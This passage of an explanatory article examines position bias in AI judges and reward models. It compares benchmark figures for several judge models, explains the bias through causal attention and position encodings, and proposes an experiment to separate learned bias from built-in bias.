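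Some judges report only a verdict, without probabilities. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, count a pair as a tie if the judge picks different winners in the two orders. Developers can also train judges to be consistent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a judge both for being correct and for giving the same verdict in both orders. Consistency alone would be a poor goal, since a judge that always picked the longer response would be perfectly consistent.

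Mukherjee and Sitaram found that averaging over both orders raised the mean accuracy of 50 judges on eight benchmarks from 57.7% to 62.5%. But on a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer is the worse one, averaging lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had been partly hiding a bias towards longer answers.

None of these methods repairs labels from a study that always put a new model's responses in the favoured slot. A reward model trained on flipped copies would learn to overrate those responses in both orders.

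### How large the bias is in AI judges

The most detailed recent figures come from *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark by Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (November 2026). Twelve AI judges compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and could declare a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. On average, the judges chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%.

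| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Verdict unchanged by the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

The average mostly reflects the weaker judges. The five judges that agreed best with people chose the first slot both times in 2.8% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.0%, a slight lean toward the second slot, opposite to the average. These five are models from 2025 or earlier, so the average is even less informative about the strongest judges now available.

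Stronger models can still have a large bias. In a March 2026 study, Wedgwood and colleagues put the responses in random order and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second one 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%. The human choices were evenly split because of the later shuffling, so the even split isn't evidence that people were less biased.

Without a tie option, judges may choose by position more often, as people seem to. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120b chose the same slot twice in 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%. Choosing at random would give 50%. These figures combine both slots, so they don't show which one the judges favoured.

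*BayesJudge* (2026) counts the two slots separately in a test on summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot in both orders once. For GPT-4o-mini the counts were 273 and 27, although the same model clearly favoured the first slot in PRIMEAPE. Shi and colleagues found similar reversals between tasks in over 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges. They also gave judges identical inputs several times and concluded that the position bias of capable judges was not random variation. The bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and hardly at all on their length.

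A developer therefore can't correct for a judge's position bias with a published figure. They have to measure the bias on their own task, with the same prompt and options.

### Why language models depend on order

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer of the network, an operation called attention passes information between tokens. Nearly all current language models use *causal* attention, in which a token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. The model can therefore use the first response when it processes the second, but not the reverse.

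Most models also use a position encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that only causal attention and position encoding can cause position bias, because the network's other operations give the same result wherever a piece of text appears. In an experiment with twenty documents, causal attention generally favoured text far from the end of the input, while rotary encoding, the most common kind, favoured nearby text.

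Causal attention can favour early text. Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and to every token before it. After one layer, the first token supplies a third of the information in the last one. After two layers it supplies 61%, because part of what the last token takes from the second came from the first. After three layers it supplies 79%. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network made only of causal attention, this share approaches 100% as layers are added. Rotary encoding works against this bias by weakening the links between distant tokens.

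*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that large modern models don't show this collapse onto the first token. The explanation is also consistent with a bias towards either response, because one component favours early text and the other favours late text. It doesn't predict that GPT-4o-mini would favour the first response in one test and the second in another.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the explanation to remove the bias without retraining. Their method, PINE, lets the two responses attend to each other and assigns their positions by the relevance the model computes for them, not by their order in the input. The output no longer depends on which response came first. This raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points when models judged pairs of reasoning answers. But the method would block any dependence on order, including one learned from human labels, so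 its success isn't evidence of where the bias came from. A preference for the name "Response A" could also remain if the name moves with the response.

None of this is a Simon effect, because an AI judge has no screen or hands, so neither the stimulus nor the response has a left or right side. For a human labeler, a response's side, reading order, name and button usually go together, but an AI judge has only the reading order and name. Similar rates of choosing the second response don't imply a similar cause. GPT-5.1 chose it 53.1% of the time, and HelpSteer2's annotators chose it 53.3% of the time when they had a preference. GPT-5.1's rate comes from a network processing a sequence of tokens, while the annotators' rate may only reflect that the better response was second slightly more often.

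### Learned from people or built in

A pairwise reward model trained on human labels could have a slot preference from both sources. To separate them, developers could train copies of the same language model on three versions of one dataset:

1. The original, with responses in the order that the labelers saw.
2. A mirrored version, in which every Response 1 becomes Response 2 and the labels change to match.
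3. A version that contains both, which is the same as adding flipped copies.

They would then measure each model's b by showing it new pairs in both orders. A preference learned from the labels should change direction between the original and the mirrored version, while one that was there before training on the labels should stay the same. If both contribute and their effects add, the built-in part is half the sum of the two values of b and the learned part is half the difference. For example, a built-in preference of 0.3 for the first slot and a learned preference of 0.2 for the second would give a b of 0.1 with the original data and 0.5 with the mirrored data. The third model should have a b of 0.3.

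If it doesn't, the two sources interact, and results from Wu and colleagues give some reason to expect that. They trained small networks to find a matching item in a list, using data in which the match was always first or last. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends, while those with causal attention and no encoding favoured only the beginning. Depending on its design, a network may therefore learn a human preference for the first slot more or less easily than one for the second.

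The built-in part would still combine the effects of the network's design and its earlier training data, which may include other people's preference labels. Separating these effects requires training from scratch on data with no position bias. Wu and colleagues also did this, placing the match at random. Their networks still favoured earlier positions, and those with more layers did so more strongly, so a network's design can produce position bias without biased data. However, these networks were tiny and did not compare responses, and repeating the experiment with a full-sized judge would be expensive. The three-way comparison needs only ordinary reward-model training and a dataset that records the slots, such as HelpSteer2.
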